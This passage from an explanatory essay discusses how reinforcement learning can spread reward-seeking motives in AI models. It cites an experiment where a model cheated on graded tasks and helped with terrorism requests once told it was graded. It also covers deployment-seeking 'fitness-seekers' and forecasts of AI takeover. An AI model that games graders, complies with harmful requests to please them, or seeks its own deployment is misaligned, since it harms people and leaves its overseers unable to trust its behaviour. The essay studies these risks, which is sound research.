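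Newer models show signs of similar behaviour, although it may be limited to certain situations. *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an August 2026 experiment in which Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the worst training environments it could find. The model readily cheated on graded tasks but still refused ordinary requests to help with terrorism. It complied with such requests when the researchers told it that it would be graded and made the grader obvious.

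OpenAI has found that reinforcement learning can also spread good behaviour. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models…* reports that mixing in a small share of training on traits such as honesty improved a model on 44 of 53 benchmarks. A reward-seeker might also improve if it recognised the benchmarks as tests. Reward-seeking does not explain as easily why the model also became harder to corrupt with further training. Running the contrastive test on this model would help settle the question.

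### How training can spread a trait nobody rewarded

A trait can become more common just because it tends to occur alongside success. The Price equation, from evolutionary biology, describes this. When answers spread in proportion to their reward, the change in how common a trait is equals

covariance of reward and trait / average reward

Suppose a model writes ten answers, and in five of them it guesses what the grader wants. Four of those five are correct, compared with two of the other five. Each correct answer earns 1 point, whether or not the model guessed. The average reward is 0.6 and the covariance between guessing and reward is 0.4 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.1, so the share of answers that involve guessing rises by 0.1 / 0.6 ≈ 17 percentage points, from 50% to 67%. Real training changes a model much more gradually, but in the same direction.

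*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) shows the effect in a tiny artificial policy, where traits rose or fell according to their correlation with reward, and tests the equation on small language models. Even a useful trait can't spread if it never appears. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for the same amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work everywhere, such as seeking reward.

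*Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model, and the reason is easy to see in a made-up example. Suppose each training update multiplies the odds of any strategy that helped by 1.1, and reward-seeking starts out a million times less likely than a trick that works in one environment. With 200 updates in a single environment, both grow equally and reward-seeking stays a million times behind. If the updates are spread over ten environments, each local trick gets only 20 of them, while reward-seeking gets all 200. It gains on each trick by a factor of

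1.1¹⁸⁰ ≈ 28 million

which is more than enough to overtake. This assumes that reward-seeking works equally well everywhere and that no single honest strategy does. An agent that simply tried to do each task well would have the same advantage.

Training might also favour motives other than reward-seeking. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* points out that an AI might want to be deployed, whether or not it gets reward. The contrastive test could miss such a model if it didn't think pleasing the grader would help it get deployed.

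### Measurements and forecasts

These results show that a reward can produce motives its designers didn't intend, and that this isn't unique to brain-like agents. They don't show that a general intelligence would try to take over. The clearest evidence comes from toy policies and small models. The o3 experiments used a much more capable system, but they measured broken promises and coding style, not long-term plans to gain power.

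Claims about takeover are still forecasts. Christiano puts the risk at roughly 50% if developers build AI as fast and as easily as they can. Byrnes expects superintelligent brain-like AGI in 5 to 25 years, though he says it could take more or less time. Neither estimate comes from an experiment. Reward-seeking in o3 weakens the idea that developers can avoid the problem by staying with conventional models, but it doesn't confirm Byrnes's argument about planners that don't exist yet.

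A builder can run a simple version of the contrastive test on a small brain-like agent, such as a simulated robot, by offering it two docks. One charges the battery but leaves the gauge unchanged, and the other raises the gauge without charging the battery. If the robot's drive uses the gauge, it will probably learn to prefer the useless dock, much as Metoyer's agents learned to reset their needs. Testing copies saved throughout training would let the builder catch a growing preference early, when it is easier to correct.
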